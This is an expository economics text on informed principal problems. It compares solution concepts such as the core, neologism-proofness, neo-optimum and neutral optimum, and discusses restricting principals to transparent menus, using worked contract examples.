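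Clark restores the lower bound by requiring payoff-plausibility, which limits what the agent can believe after an unexpected offer. When a better type of principal makes the agent's effort more productive, as in this example, every type then earns at least her benchmark payoff. Types can still pool under this requirement if the contract leaves the principal some choice over her later actions, as publishers' contracts with authors often do. If each contract must commit her to a single payment scheme, as earlier papers assumed, payoff-plausibility typically leaves only outcomes in which the types separate completely.

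## Choosing among the possible solutions

Different types of principal want different contracts, but they all have to make the same offer. In the job-market example, when three workers in four are highly productive, the equilibrium payoffs form a triangle. In the two-project example at even odds, any two fees between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 form an equilibrium, and a principal who wants A prefers the equilibria with a low fee for A. A modeller who wants a single prediction needs a way to settle these conflicts between types.

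### When one project is more likely

Suppose the principal wants project A with probability 0.8 instead of one half. After the agent signs, she names a project and pays p₁ for A or p₂ for B. An agent of type b, for whom A costs 1 and B nothing, expects a cost of 0.8, while type a expects only 0.2. Both sign if the average fee covers the larger cost, so she can choose any fees with

0.8p₁ + 0.2p₂ = 0.8.

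| Fee for A | Fee for B | Principal who wants A earns | Principal who wants B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 9.25 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Her average payoff is 9.2 in every row, so maximising the average does not single out one row.

Instead of the fees of 0.9 and 0.4, the principal could offer 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If she wants A, she earns 9.1 either way, and if she wants B, she earns 9.9 instead of 9.6. The agent signs if he thinks the two projects are equally likely, because the average fee and his average cost are then both 0.5. This belief is reasonable if every principal who wants B switches to the new offer, along with a quarter of those who want A, who are indifferent. The switchers from each group then make up 0.2 of all principals.

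The new offer depends on that belief. If the agent still thought A had probability 0.8, he would expect a fee of 0.74, and type b would refuse. But the contract that lets the agent decide which project pays 1 and which pays nothing works at any belief, perhaps with a tiny bonus for signing. If he thinks A is more likely, he chooses to be paid 1 for A, and a principal who wants B earns 10. If he thinks B is more likely, a principal who wants A earns 10. If he thinks they are equally likely, the two types' earnings add up to 19, compared with 18.7 under fees of 0.9 and 0.4. At every belief, some type gains by offering this contract, so those fees are not an equilibrium.

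The same argument rules out every split except fees of 1 and 0, which give the two types payoffs of 9 and 10. The rarer type gets the whole gain from concealment, and the common type earns only her public-information payoff. At these odds, type b is the agent who might refuse, and each type of principal pays exactly what her project costs him. In terms of slack trading, principals who want A have more slack with type a than the others can use, so the price of that slack is zero. Mylovanov and Tröger found the same pattern in their 2009 partnership example. When the principal is more likely to be the type who sells, the price is 1, so the seller gains 1 and the rarer buyer gains 2.

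### What counts as an objection

Most solution concepts for this problem require that an allocation be feasible at the prior belief and that there be no valid objection to it. An objection is an alternative allocation paired with a belief about the principal's type at which the agent would accept it. The concepts differ in which beliefs an objection may use and which types of principal must gain from it.

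| Concept | What the agent may believe about the objector | Who must gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Her type belongs to some group that includes everyone who gains, with the prior odds within the group. The alternative must be feasible for every such group. | At least one type |
| Strong unconstrained Pareto optimum | Anything | At least one type he thinks possible, and no type may lose |
| Strong neologism-proofness | Anything, but he must rule out types who would lose and types who already earn the most they ever could | At least one type he thinks possible |
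| Interim optimality | Anything | Every type he thinks possible |
| Neologism-proofness | Only what Bayes' rule implies if types who gain object, types who lose do not, and indifferent types may do either | At least one type |

The core, which Myerson proposed in 1983, includes the fees of 0.9 and 0.4, even though that allocation is not an equilibrium. An alternative that benefited only the principal who wants B would have to remain feasible when the agent was sure that the principal wanted B, and the principal could then earn at most 9. The same holds for a principal who wants A. An alternative that both types preferred would have to be feasible at the prior, but no such alternative is feasible.

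The core also leaves out some equilibria. When three workers in four are highly productive, for example, it excludes the RSW allocation, which has payoffs of 1 and 1.5, because both types would prefer the flat wage of 1.75. Myerson calls an equilibrium of the contract-proposal game with finite mechanisms an expectational equilibrium. Being an expectational equilibrium neither implies nor follows from being in the core.

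Myerson's strong solution, a mechanism that is both safe and undominated, is the least controversial concept, but such a mechanism often does not exist. In the two-project example, a fee of 1 for either project is safe, but the fees of 1 and 0 dominate it. In the job-market example, the RSW allocation is a strong solution when high types make up less than half of all workers. Otherwise, a flat wage dominates it and no strong solution exists.

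Maskin and Tirole's 1990 paper introduced the strong unconstrained Pareto optimum. It is more demanding than the core because an objection can assume any belief the agent might hold and need not give the principal a reason to report her type honestly. The fees of 1 and 0 satisfy it. If the agent thinks she wants A with probability b, the two types get 10 − b on average under these fees. No contract he would accept can give them more on average than 10 minus the larger of b and 1 − b, so no type he considers possible can gain unless another loses. In Maskin and Tirole's own model, the strong unconstrained Pareto optimum is the only equilibrium outcome.

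Under common values, allowing any belief permits too many objections. In the job-market example, suppose the objection is a wage of 2 with no task, and the employer is certain that only a high type would ask for it. Both types would earn 2. Every contract the employer would accept at the prior pays a high type less than 2, so this objection defeats all of them, and no strong unconstrained Pareto optimum exists. Strong neologism-proofness, Mylovanov and Tröger's extension of Maskin and Tirole's concept to more general private-values models, fails for the same reason.

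*Informed Information Design* (Skreta and Koessler, 2022) introduced interim optimality for a principal who controls what others learn. For example, a seller who knows her product's quality might choose which tests it undergoes. In the main model, the tests depend on the true quality, so she cannot misreport it. Ordinary equilibrium predicts very little in some of these games, because buyers can respond to any unexpected test with a belief that cancels what the test revealed. Skreta and Koessler prove that an interim-optimal mechanism always exists in their setting and is always an equilibrium. They also give examples in which strongly neologism-proof allocations and strong unconstrained Pareto optima do not exist, and others in which the core contains allocations that are not equilibria.

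No contract is interim optimal in the job-market example, where the worker can lie about her type. Here too, a wage of 2 defeats every contract, because the employer thinks only one type is possible and that type gains from the wage.

### Objections the agent could believe

In the two-project example, an offer of 0.85 for A and 0.15 for B at even odds is a valid objection to fees of 0.9 and 0.4 under interim optimality. It pays 9.15 and 9.85, so both types gain. But then both will make the offer, and the agent should still believe that A has probability 0.8. He would then expect a fee of 0.71, and type b would refuse.

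Joseph Farrell's idea of a neologism, from a 1993 paper on signalling games, deals with this. Mylovanov and Tröger adapt it in *Neo-Optimum*. The rule uses the ratio of the agent's new belief to his prior belief for each type. This ratio must be the same for all types who gain, no higher for types who are indifferent, and zero for types who lose. The offer of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfies the rule, because the principal who wants B gains and has a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, while the one who wants A is indifferent and has a ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The offer of 0.85 and 0.15 at even odds has the same two ratios, but it fails because both types gain, so their ratios would have to be equal.

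Even with this stricter rule, some problems have no feasible allocation that withstands every objection. In the job-market example where three in four workers are high types, both types prefer the flat wage of 1.75 to any other feasible contract, so it rules out all the others. But a high type could object to the flat wage by asking for a wage of 2 with a task of 0.4. Her payoff would rise to 1.8, while a low type's would fall to 1.6 under the same contract. Only a high type would make this request, and an employer who realises this breaks even.

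Most researchers after Farrell responded by permitting fewer neologisms. Mylovanov and Tröger permit all of them but do not require the payoffs that withstand them to be feasible. Their solution, the neo-optimum, is an allocation that is feasible at the prior and gives every type at least as much as some limit of neologism-proof payoffs, even if no contract could deliver those payoffs.

For example, take payoffs of 1 for the low type and 1.76 for the high type. No contract can deliver them, because the most a high type can earn at the prior is 1.75. But they are neologism-proof:

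- If both types gained from an alternative, the employer would keep his prior belief, and the high type could earn at most 1.75.
- If the low type gained and the high type was indifferent, the employer would be no more optimistic than before, so the high type could not earn 1.76.
- If only the low type wanted the alternative, the employer would know her type and pay her no more than 1.
- If only the high type gained, the low type would have to earn 1 or less by copying her. That requires a task of at least 1 at the maximum wage of 2, which leaves the high type at most 1.5.

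The same is true if the high type's payoff is 1.751 or 1.7501, so payoffs of 1 and 1.75 are a limit of neologism-proof payoffs. The flat wage gives both types at least that much, so it is a neo-optimum. The RSW allocation is not a neo-optimum, because the flat wage defeats all payoffs close to 1 and 1.5 and any lower payoffs.

Payoffs of 1 for the low type and 1.76 for the high type withstand every objection, but not if the low type's payoff rises to 1.75. The low type is then less tempted to copy the high type, who can distinguish herself with a smaller task. A wage of 2 with a task of 0.4 therefore defeats the more generous payoffs. The definition of neo-optimum removes this anomaly by accepting any feasible allocation that pays at least as much as a limit of neologism-proof payoffs.

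### Why neutral optima are hard to compute

Myerson's neutral optimum does not start from a particular kind of objection. He laid down four axioms that any reasonable theory of objections should satisfy:

1. If some payoffs are open to objection, so are any payoffs that give no type more.
2. If some payoffs are open to objection, so are all payoffs close enough to them.
3. Payoffs that are open to objection remain so when more outcomes become available.
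4. A strong solution is never open to objection.

Neutral optima are the allocations that are solutions under every theory satisfying these axioms. The concept is hard to use because the third axiom, the extension axiom, requires comparing the modeller's problem with other problems that have additional outcomes. An allocation is a neutral optimum if it gives every type a payoff at least as high as a limit of payoffs from strong solutions in such enlarged problems.

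Myerson turned this into a calculation, which is short for the job-market example with three high types in four. Give the high type's payoff a weight of τ between 3/4 and 1 and the low type's payoff a weight of 1 − τ, and find the feasible allocation with the largest weighted sum. It is always the flat wage of 1.75. The constraint that the low type must not gain by copying the high type has a shadow price of τ − 3/4. Myerson's warranted claims, ω_L and ω_H, are what the two types would earn in a strong solution of an enlarged problem with the same weights and shadow prices. Here they solve

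¼ω_L = ¼ × 1 and τω_H − (τ − ¾)ω_L = ¾ × 2.

The right-hand sides are each type's probability times her productivity. The solution is ω_L = 1 and ω_H = 1 + 0.75/τ. The high type's claim is 2 when τ is 3/4 and falls towards 1.75 as τ approaches 1. The flat wage meets both claims only in that limit, where the low type's weight goes to zero, so it is a neutral optimum. The limiting claims, 1 and 1.75, are the payoffs that made the flat wage a neo-optimum.

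The two-project example is easier because neither type of principal is tempted to lie. Each type's claim is the value of her project minus its cost to type b, the agent who might refuse. These claims are 9 and 10, the payoffs from fees of 1 and 0.

When outcomes are finite, maximising a weighted sum of payoffs is a linear program with the weights as parameters. With more types, the modeller has to find the weights, the shadow prices and the allocation together, and then take limits. Balkenborg and Makris (2009), in *Neutral Optima in Informed Principal Problems with Common Values*, solve a case with a firm's owner and a manager of one of two types, and arrive at the assured allocation. Even with two types, they have to consider separately the cases in which neither manager, only the efficient one, or only the inefficient one is indifferent about copying the other.

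Mylovanov and Tröger write that most later papers ignored neutral optima because these optima are so hard to compute. They name Severinov's 2008 article, which covers correlated types, as one of the few exceptions.

### Why signalling refinements select different contracts

Because the offer is a signal, a modeller might try to choose among equilibria with the standard tools for signalling games. The best known is the intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps, which requires the agent to give zero probability to any type of principal who could not gain from an unexpected offer, however favourably the agent responded.

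In the job-market example, the criterion eliminates the flat wage of 1.75. A low type could not gain from asking for a task of 0.4, because she would earn only 1.6 even at the maximum wage. The employer must therefore attribute the request to a high type, who does gain from it. The RSW allocation satisfies the criterion because either type could gain by asking for the flat wage, so the employer may assume that a low type is asking and refuse. The result is the same when 999 workers in 1,000 are high types, although both types would then earn 1.999 from a flat wage.

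Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the principal can choose the equilibrium as well as the rules. In ordinary mechanism design she can, because she can tell the parties how she expects them to play. A principal with this power would not accept payoffs of 1 and 1.5 when every type could have 1.75. Mylovanov and Tröger point out in their 2026 paper that all refinements consistent with strategic stability, including the intuitive criterion, permit such outcomes. At a neutral optimum, no other direct mechanism is strictly better for every type.

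Another option is to choose the equilibrium with the highest average payoff for the principal. This requires comparing the payoffs of different types. Measuring one type's payoff in units half as large would not change that type's behaviour or the set of neo-optima, but it might change which equilibrium has the highest average.

An allocation with the highest average payoff may also fail to be an equilibrium. If 45 per cent of workers are high types, a flat wage of 1.45 gives the highest average payoff, but a high type can secure 1.5 with the RSW contract. In this case, the RSW allocation is the only equilibrium and the only neo-optimum.

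### How the concepts fit together

For decades nobody knew how Myerson's neutral optimum related to the concepts that Maskin and Tirole and later authors used for private values. In the 2025 version of *Neo-Optimum*, Mylovanov and Tröger prove that every neutral optimum is a neo-optimum, and that every neo-optimum is both an equilibrium and in the core. Myerson had shown that a neutral optimum exists whenever types and outcomes are finite, so a neo-optimum also exists in those problems, including ones with several agents and moral hazard.

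Mylovanov and Tröger also prove that neo-optimum, interim optimality and strong neologism-proofness are equivalent under generalised private values, which are private values in which the principal's payoff may depend on the agents' types. The equivalence requires that the parties' types be independent and that some rule strictly satisfy all the agents' constraints. In January 2026, Mylovanov and Tröger revised the paper and moved the private-values results into a companion paper, *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings*.

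Every neutral optimum in these settings is therefore strongly neologism-proof, and in Maskin and Tirole's model it is also a strong unconstrained Pareto optimum. If there is only one strongly neologism-proof solution, as in the two-project example at odds of 0.8, it is the neutral optimum. With quasi-linear payoffs, every neutral optimum gives the principal the highest possible average payoff.

The difficult step is to show that an objection with an unreasonable belief can always be turned into a neologism. In the earlier example, both types prefer the offer of 0.85 and 0.15 at even odds to fees of 0.9 and 0.4. Suppose the offer is changed so that, about half a per cent of the time, the principal who wants A gets project B for 0.15, the terms meant for the other type. If the probability that she is the objector is raised slightly to match, the agent still faces an equal chance of A for 0.85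 or B for 0.15. Her payoff falls from 9.15 to 9.1, which makes her indifferent between the new offer and the 0.9 fee. Only the principal who wants B still gains, so Bayes' rule now permits the belief.

With many types, each change of this kind can tempt another type to lie. The number of incentive constraints grows with the square of the number of types. Mylovanov and Tröger suggest this may be why the question stayed open so long.

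### What remains difficult

By Mylovanov and Tröger's general theorem, every neutral optimum is a neo-optimum, but not the reverse. When a problem has several neo-optima, the theorem does not show which are neutral. The job-market example has several neo-optima when exactly half the workers are high types. They all pay the high type 1.5, and they pay the low type anything from 1 to 1.5.

Common values remain harder than private values because the equivalence does not apply. The modeller has to work out which payoffs are neologism-proof and then find the feasible allocations that pay at least as much as a limit of them. For Balkenborg and Makris's class of models, *An Undominated Mechanism for a Class of Informed Principal Problems* shows that the assured allocation is the only neutral optimum when the principal has two types. With three or more types, it is a neutral optimum if each type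 gets different terms. In their 2009 paper, Balkenborg and Makris left open whether other neutral optima could exist in that case, and what neutral optima look like when several types share the same terms. Mylovanov and Tröger add that the assured allocation is not even a neo-optimum if a lottery dominates it.

All these solutions also assume that the principal knows the agent's beliefs before her offer. Balkenborg and Makris acknowledge that their mechanism may not be robust if she does not. In the two-project example, the solution is a fee of 1 for A and nothing for B if A has probability 0.51, and the reverse if it has probability 0.49. If the principal offered the first pair of fees to an agent who gave A a prior probability of 0.49, type a would refuse, because he would expect to be paid 0.49 for work that cost him 0.51.

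## Restricting the principal to transparent menus

The difficulties so far arise because the principal can still say or do something after the agent has accepted. Zheng removed this possibility by assumption. In Zheng's model, a seller auctions an object, the winner may resell it to a losing bidder, and the new owner may resell it again. Each owner chooses the rules for her own sale, which turn the bidders' actions into a lottery over who gets the object, who pays what, and which bids become public. Zheng requires the rules to be transparent, meaning that once the owner has chosen them, their result does not depend on anything she says or does.

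An owner can still use what she knows when she chooses the rules, for example by setting a high price if she values the object highly. But she cannot influence the price once bidding starts, or pick from a list once a buyer has signed. Transparency in this sense does not require her to show the bidders anything. She decides which bids become public, so the bidders may learn little except who won.

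Zheng says the restriction is meant to "avoid the unsettled issue of mechanism design by privately informed principals". Everybody knows the first seller's value, so her auction raises no such issue. But every later owner is a former bidder whose value is private, so she faces an informed principal problem when she resells. Zheng's bidders can have any value in an interval, while Maskin and Tirole's theory covered only a finite number of types.

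Zheng adds, too broadly, that the restriction is harmless when types are discrete, values are private and payoffs are quasi-linear, citing Maskin and Tirole's Proposition 11. The two-project example has all three features, but an option contract earns the principal 9.5 there, while the best transparent mechanism earns her 9. The restriction is easier to defend in Zheng's own model, where a winner who resells to one rival is like the seller with a hidden cost, who posts a price and gains nothing from secrecy. Mylovanov and Tröger pointed out in 2008 that their irrelevance result can justify the restriction after the fact in Zheng's paper and in other models of auctions with resale.

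The issue is also more settled than it was in 2002. In a 2012 working paper on independent private values and quasi-linear payoffs, Mylovanov and Tröger showed that a solution exists in essentially any problem with finitely many types, and also with continuous types if utility is linear.

### Who picks from the menu

By the taxation principle, a transparent mechanism with one agent is equivalent to a menu. With several agents, it can be any game among them, such as an auction.

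The word "menu" can mislead because economists also use it for contracts from which the principal picks. *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities* (Segal and Whinston, 2003) studies a principal who makes separate deals with several agents and can offer "menu contracts from which the principal chooses". These option contracts interest Segal and Whinston because the contracts limit what can happen in equilibrium without any special assumption about the agents' beliefs.

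The two-project example has contracts of both kinds.

| Contract | Who chooses last | Does the agent need to guess which project she wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Project A for 1 | Agent, who accepts or refuses | No |
| Either project for 0.5, and she names it | Principal | Yes, to decide whether to sign |
| He decides which project pays 1 and which pays nothing, and she then names one | Principal | Yes, to decide where to put the 1 |

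Only the first contract is transparent. The third is a menu of menus, since the agent picks one of two price lists and the principal then picks a project from the chosen list. The warehouse contract with fees of 61 and 31 had the same form.

Pęski explains why an informed party might want to offer a menu of menus. Suppose Alice is considering two offers to Bob. Whatever Bob believes about her, he would accept at least one of them, but he would not accept the same one at every belief. If she makes only one offer, he may form a belief that leads him to refuse it. If she makes both, he can choose the one that suits his belief. The transparency restriction prevents her from protecting herself this way, but with private values it also makes the protection unnecessary, as the warehouse example shows.

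### Solving the game backwards

Suppose the warehouse owner may offer only menus. The modeller can start with the guard's choice, which comes last. If an item on the menu is three hours by day for 30, an early riser breaks even on it and a late riser loses 30. Neither figure depends on why the owner made the offer. In general, if the agent is of type i and gives probability b(t) to each type t of principal, his expected payoff from item x is

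Σ b(t) u(x, i) = u(x, i),

because the probabilities add up to 1. He simply picks the item he likes best. His choice also ends the interaction, so he need not worry about what it reveals about him.

Under the flat fee of 45, by contrast, he has to predict which shift the owner will name, so his belief about her type matters. The modeller then faces the circular problem described in the first section.

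With menus, the modeller can instead go straight to the owner's choice. Suppose she needs days. She knows what each kind of guard would pick from any menu, so she faces the same problem as the firm selling quality to a buyer. Here are some of her options.

| Menu | Early riser takes | Late riser takes | She earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours by day for 30 | 3 hours | Nothing | 22.5 |
| 3 hours by day for 40, or 1 hour by day for 20 | 3 hours | 1 hour | 20 |
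| 3 hours by day for 60 | 3 hours | 3 hours | 15 |

Each hour she offers to late risers earns her 5 when she meets one, but she must pay early risers 10 more to stop them from taking the late risers' item. The first menu is therefore best. An owner who needs nights solves the same problem with the shifts swapped.

Each type of owner thus posts a contract for the shift she needs, at a fee of 30. These contracts were not an equilibrium when the owner could offer the contract with fees of 61 and 31. That contract lets her name the shift after the guard has signed, so the restriction rules it out.

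Transparent menus also remove the problem of unexpected offers. If the owner posts a menu that the guard did not foresee, Bayes' rule still does not restrict his beliefs about her, but he picks the same item whatever he believes. His beliefs therefore cannot deter her from deviating, and each type earns her public-information payoff. The modeller needs neither the inscrutability principle nor a way to choose among equilibria.

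If the agent likes two items equally, his beliefs could still affect which one he takes, but the principal can break the tie by paying slightly more for the item she prefers. The modeller still has to exclude menus with no best item, such as the contract that paid 10 − 1/n for naming the number n.

### What a list of menus can achieve

Outsiders often limit what a principal may offer. A regulator may restrict an insurer's plans, and a manufacturer may restrict a retailer's prices. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) works out what an outsider can achieve this way. In the model, an overseer lists the menus that an informed intermediary may offer. The intermediary learns her type and either offers one of these menus or declines to deal. The agent learns his type and either picks an item from the menu or refuses. Thereze and Vaidya call the overseer the principal, but the intermediary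 is better called the "proposer" here because she proposes the contract.

Let Y(t, i) be the outcome when the proposer is of type t and the agent is of type i. The overseer can attain the rule Y if some list of menus has an equilibrium that produces it. Under private values, the overseer can attain Y exactly when it satisfies one set of conditions for the proposer and another for the agent (Thereze and Vaidya, Theorem 1).

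The proposer's conditions hold on average over the agent's types. Write w(x, t) for her payoff from outcome x, p(i|t) for the probability she gives to agent type i, and o for no deal. For any two of her types t and s,

Σ p(i|t) w(Y(t, i), t) ≥ Σ p(i|t) w(Y(s, i), t) and Σ p(i|t) w(Y(t, i), t) ≥ w(o, t),

where the sums run over the agent's types. These are Bayesian incentives and interim participation.

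The agent's conditions hold for every type t of proposer separately. For any two of his types i and j,

u(Y(t, i), i) ≥ u(Y(t, j), i) and u(Y(t, i), i) ≥ u(o, i).

A transparent menu must give the agent dominant-strategy incentives and satisfy his participation constraint ex post. These conditions are stricter than the principal's because the agent moves second. The principal chooses the menu before she learns anything about his type, but he sees it before he chooses, and it may reveal her type.

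For example, suppose a regulator wants every guard to get some work, even if the owner's shift does not suit him. Under the regulator's rule, a guard works three hours for 40 if the shift suits him and one hour for 20 if it does not. When the owner needs days, an early riser gains 10 from either item, while a late riser breaks even on the one-hour item and would lose 20 on the three-hour item. When she needs nights, the two guards' payoffs are swapped. An owner who needs days has no use for night hours, so she would not offer the night menu. All the conditions hold, and the regulator can achieve this rule by allowing only the day menu and the night menu.

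The owner then earns 20 and the guard gains 5 on average, for a total of 25. If the owner could offer any menu, she would drop the short item and cut the fee for the long one to 30, and the total would fall to 22.5. The theorem therefore covers every outcome that some list of menus can achieve, while the backward solution gives what a principal does when she can offer any menu.

The matching contract and the option contract with a fee of 0.5 both violate the agent's conditions, because the agent takes a loss under each when the principal's wish does not suit him. No list of menus can reproduce either contract.

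### Why the theorem holds

Suppose some list of menus produces Y in equilibrium. Each type of proposer could have offered another type's menu, and the agent would have responded as he does to that type, since he sees only the menu. She could also have declined to deal. Neither would have made her better off, so Y satisfies her incentive and participation conditions.

Suppose a proposer of type t offers a menu from which agent type i picks Y(t, i) and agent type j picks Y(t, j). Type i could have picked Y(t, j) or refused, but he preferred Y(t, i). He may not know the proposer's type, but his payoff from an item does not depend on it, so he would make the same choice if he knew. The agent's conditions therefore hold for type t. If the proposer chooses at random among several menus, the comparison holds for each menu and so holds on average.

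For the other direction, suppose Y satisfies all the conditions. Suppose also that the proposer, whatever her type, can offer only menus from a set with one menu for each type t, which lists Y(t, i) for every agent type i. An agent of type i who sees the menu for type t prefers Y(t, i) to everything else on it and to refusing, whatever he believes about the proposer. A proposer of type t who offered the menu for type s would therefore get Y(s, i) from each agent type i, just as if she had reported type s to a go-between who applied Y. Under her conditions, she would not gain from doing this, so each type offers her own menu and the result is Y.

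In this construction, the proposer's choice of menu can reveal her type completely. This does not hurt her under private values, because the agent has no use for the information. If the overseer could allow any mechanism, it would allow a single one in which both parties report their types, as in Myerson's inscrutability principle. The agent's conditions would then have to hold only on average. The disadvantage of menus is that they require a stricter version of these conditions.

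The theorem allows the parties' types to be correlated, but it rules out the bets that make correlation valuable. In the earlier example of such a bet, a high-cost agent loses 6 when the principal is type Y, which violates ex post participation.

### Interdependent payoffs and several agents

The proof allows the agent's type to affect the proposer's payoff, so the theorem applies unchanged to lending. A lender cares how risky a borrower is, but a borrower who knows the interest rate has no reason to care about the lender's costs. The theorem also holds when the proposer's information affects the agent's payoff, provided the agent already has the relevant part of that information. For example, an insurer may know about a customer's past accidents, which may affect how much the customer values cover. But the customer knows about them too, so he learns nothing from the insurer's choice of menu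 that would change his own choice.

With one agent, the principal offers a menu and the agent chooses from it. For example, an artist might let an auction house choose among a few approved formats. With several agents, the principal offers a game whose outcome depends only on what the agents do. Each agent's incentive and participation constraints must hold for every type of principal, but only on average over the other agents' types.

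This version also assumes that an agent who knows his own type learns nothing about the other agents' types from the proposer's. The assumption fails if the auction house can tell when many keen bidders are coming and sets a high minimum price on those days. A bidder who sees a high minimum would conclude that his rivals are keen, and he might bid differently. His beliefs about the auction house would then matter again, even though he does not care about its type for its own sake.

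### Doing without a go-between

Zheng adopted the restriction to keep the analysis manageable. Thereze and Vaidya argue that it is also realistic, partly because the overseer cannot mediate between the proposer and the agent.

A mediator can make a difference when a contract works only if each party reports without hearing the other's report, as in the example of the client and the contractor. An exposed client who heard the contractor report a low cost would claim to be steady and pay nothing instead of 10. A contractor who knew that the client was steady would claim a high cost and collect 7.5 instead of nothing. The two would need a mediator, or two sealed envelopes that they open together.

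An option contract needs neither, because the principal names the project openly after the agent has signed. The lack of a mediator is therefore a reason to exclude contracts that depend on confidential reports, but not to exclude option contracts. Zheng could not have argued from the lack of a mediator anyway, because a neutral, trustworthy mediator runs every sale in Zheng's model.

### Letting the agent check the outcome

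Thereze and Vaidya also argue that transparency lets the agent audit the proposer, because the agent chooses the outcome himself and would notice if she delivered something else. A buyer who picks an item from a price list can check that he received it at the listed price. If the seller instead used a formula to set the price from her private cost, he could not check the price without knowing that cost.

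But an option contract is just as easy to check. The agent can see that the project the principal named is on the list and that she paid him the agreed fee. He cannot check whether she wanted that project, but he does not need to, because she has no reason to name the other one.

The overseer also needs to know whether the proposer offered one of the permitted menus, and may not be able to rely on the agent to report violations. For example, a supplier who receives more than the overseer allows has no reason to complain. Thereze and Vaidya assume that the overseer can observe the contract between the other two parties, and leave collusion between those parties as an open question.

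A sale with several bidders can satisfy Zheng's definition even if the bidders cannot check the price. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The auction is transparent in Zheng's sense because the price depends only on the bids. But the winner does not see the other bids, so a seller who ran the auction herself could invent a bid just below his to raise the price.

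### Reasoning about what others believe

The third argument is that menus require less sophisticated reasoning. It relies on *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, in which Börgers and Li (2019) call a mechanism strategically simple if each party can find a best strategy using only first-order beliefs (beliefs about the other parties' preferences) and the assumption that the others avoid weakly dominated strategies. In such a mechanism, a party does not have to consider what the others believe about him. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

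One example is a price cap. A seller names any price up to the cap, or declines to trade, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Suppose her cost is 0.2, the cap is 0.8, and the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the price were fixed at 0.8, they would trade 20 per cent of the time and she would earn 0.12 on average. Because she may go lower, she charges 0.6, they trade 40 per cent of the time, and she earns 0.16 on average. She needs to know only how buyers' values are distributed.

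In a double auction, by contrast, buyer and seller name prices at the same time. The seller wants to ask just under the buyer's bid, but his bid depends on what he expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to bid, and so on.

A principal who offers a menu to one agent is in the same position as the seller with the price cap. Börgers and Li show that a mechanism is strategically simple whenever one party chooses among mechanisms in which all the others have dominant strategies. In bilateral trade, they find that the only strategically simple mechanisms are those in which one side picks a price from a list or declines to trade, and the other accepts or refuses that price.

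This second result requires a wide range of possible preferences, including every attitude to risk, so it does not cover models in which everyone is risk neutral in money. Other strategically simple mechanisms may exist in those models. Börgers and Li cite two papers on quasi-linear settings where a designer who wants revenue can do better with mechanisms that require only first-order beliefs than with the best dominant-strategy mechanism.

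If the rules are fixed, the option contract with a fee of 0.5 is strategically simple too. The agent needs only an estimate of how likely the principal is to want project A to decide whether to sign, and once he has signed, she names the project she wants. The contract stops being simple when the principal also chooses the rules, because she has to predict what the agent will infer about her from the offer. With a menu, she needs to know only how common each type of agent is, so simplicity favours menus when the principal writes the contract.

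This advantage can disappear with more participants. A first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid, is transparent in Zheng's sense, but each bidder has to think about what his rivals expect him to bid. Adding stages can have the same effect. In an example by Börgers and Li, three voters take turns striking out one of four options. The last voter needs no beliefs about the others. The second has to predict what the last will do, and the first voter's move may help, because it may reflect what the first voter believes about the last. The second voter therefore needs beliefs about the first voter's beliefs. The same difficulty could arise when an object passes through several resellers.

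Börgers and Li also stress that they isolate only one kind of simplicity. An agent can choose from a menu of forty insurance plans without thinking about the insurer's beliefs, but he may still struggle to work out which plan is best for him.

### Menus in practice

Thereze and Vaidya observe that menu-like contracting is ubiquitous. For example, shops post prices and insurers offer lists of plans. This suggests that a model with menus will often describe what people do, but it does not explain why they do it. The seller with a hidden cost posts a price even when she is free to offer any mechanism, because she gains nothing from a more elaborate one. Menus would therefore be common even without the restriction in settings where the principal gains nothing from secrecy.

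Option contracts are also common. An employer signs one when she hires someone at a fixed salary and assigns the tasks later. The warehouse owner does this when she pays a flat fee and names the shift afterwards, so a model that allowed only transparent menus would exclude her contract.

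## Measuring what the restriction costs

A modeller can calculate the cost of excluding option contracts by solving the same problem twice.

1. Find the best allocation when the agent's incentive and participation constraints have to hold only on average over the principal's types.
2. Find the best allocation when the agent must have dominant-strategy incentives and his participation constraint must hold ex post.
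3. Subtract the second payoff from the first.

The best allocation is the one that gives the principal the highest average payoff if she writes the contract for herself, or the one an outsider likes most if the outsider sets the rules. Both problems include the principal's own constraints. Under private values, Thereze and Vaidya's theorem implies that the outsider chooses from exactly the allocations that lists of menus can achieve.

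In the two-project example, the principal earns 9.5 in the first problem and 9 in the second, so the restriction lowers her payoff by 0.5. If she wants project A with probability b, the loss is the smaller of b and 1 − b. This is 0.2 when b is 0.8, and almost nothing when the agent is nearly sure which project she wants.

Neither of the stricter requirements causes this loss by itself. The principal earns 9.5 on average from the fixed fee, which meets the first requirement, and the same from the contract that lets the agent decide which project pays 1, which meets the second.

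### When the gap is zero

Under quasi-linear payoffs and independent private values, the gap equals the principal's gain from secrecy, so it is zero for the seller with a hidden cost. Separate results show when requiring dominant-strategy incentives leaves expected payoffs unchanged, whoever designs the mechanism. Manelli and Vincent proved in 2010 that any private-value auction of a single object with Bayesian incentives has a counterpart with dominant-strategy incentives in which every bidder expects the same payoff. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) extends this to any collective decision in which each party's type is a single number, types are independent, values are private, and payoffs are linear in the type and in money. The dominant-strategy counterpart also produces the same total surplus on average.

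A small auction shows how the replacement works. Two bidders each have a low or a high value with equal chance. The auction gives each bidder the object with probability 1/2 if their values match and 1/4 if they differ. Both kinds of bidder win 3/8 of the time on average, so with equal payments neither has a reason to lie. But a high-value bidder who knew that his rival's value was low would claim a low value too, because this would double his chance of winning. Moving 1/8 of probability from the matching cases to the others gives each bidder a 3/8 chance of winning whatever the two report, and leaves the averages unchanged. The general proof uses the rule with the smallest expected sum of squares among all rules with the same averages. Under that rule, a party's share never falls when his type rises.

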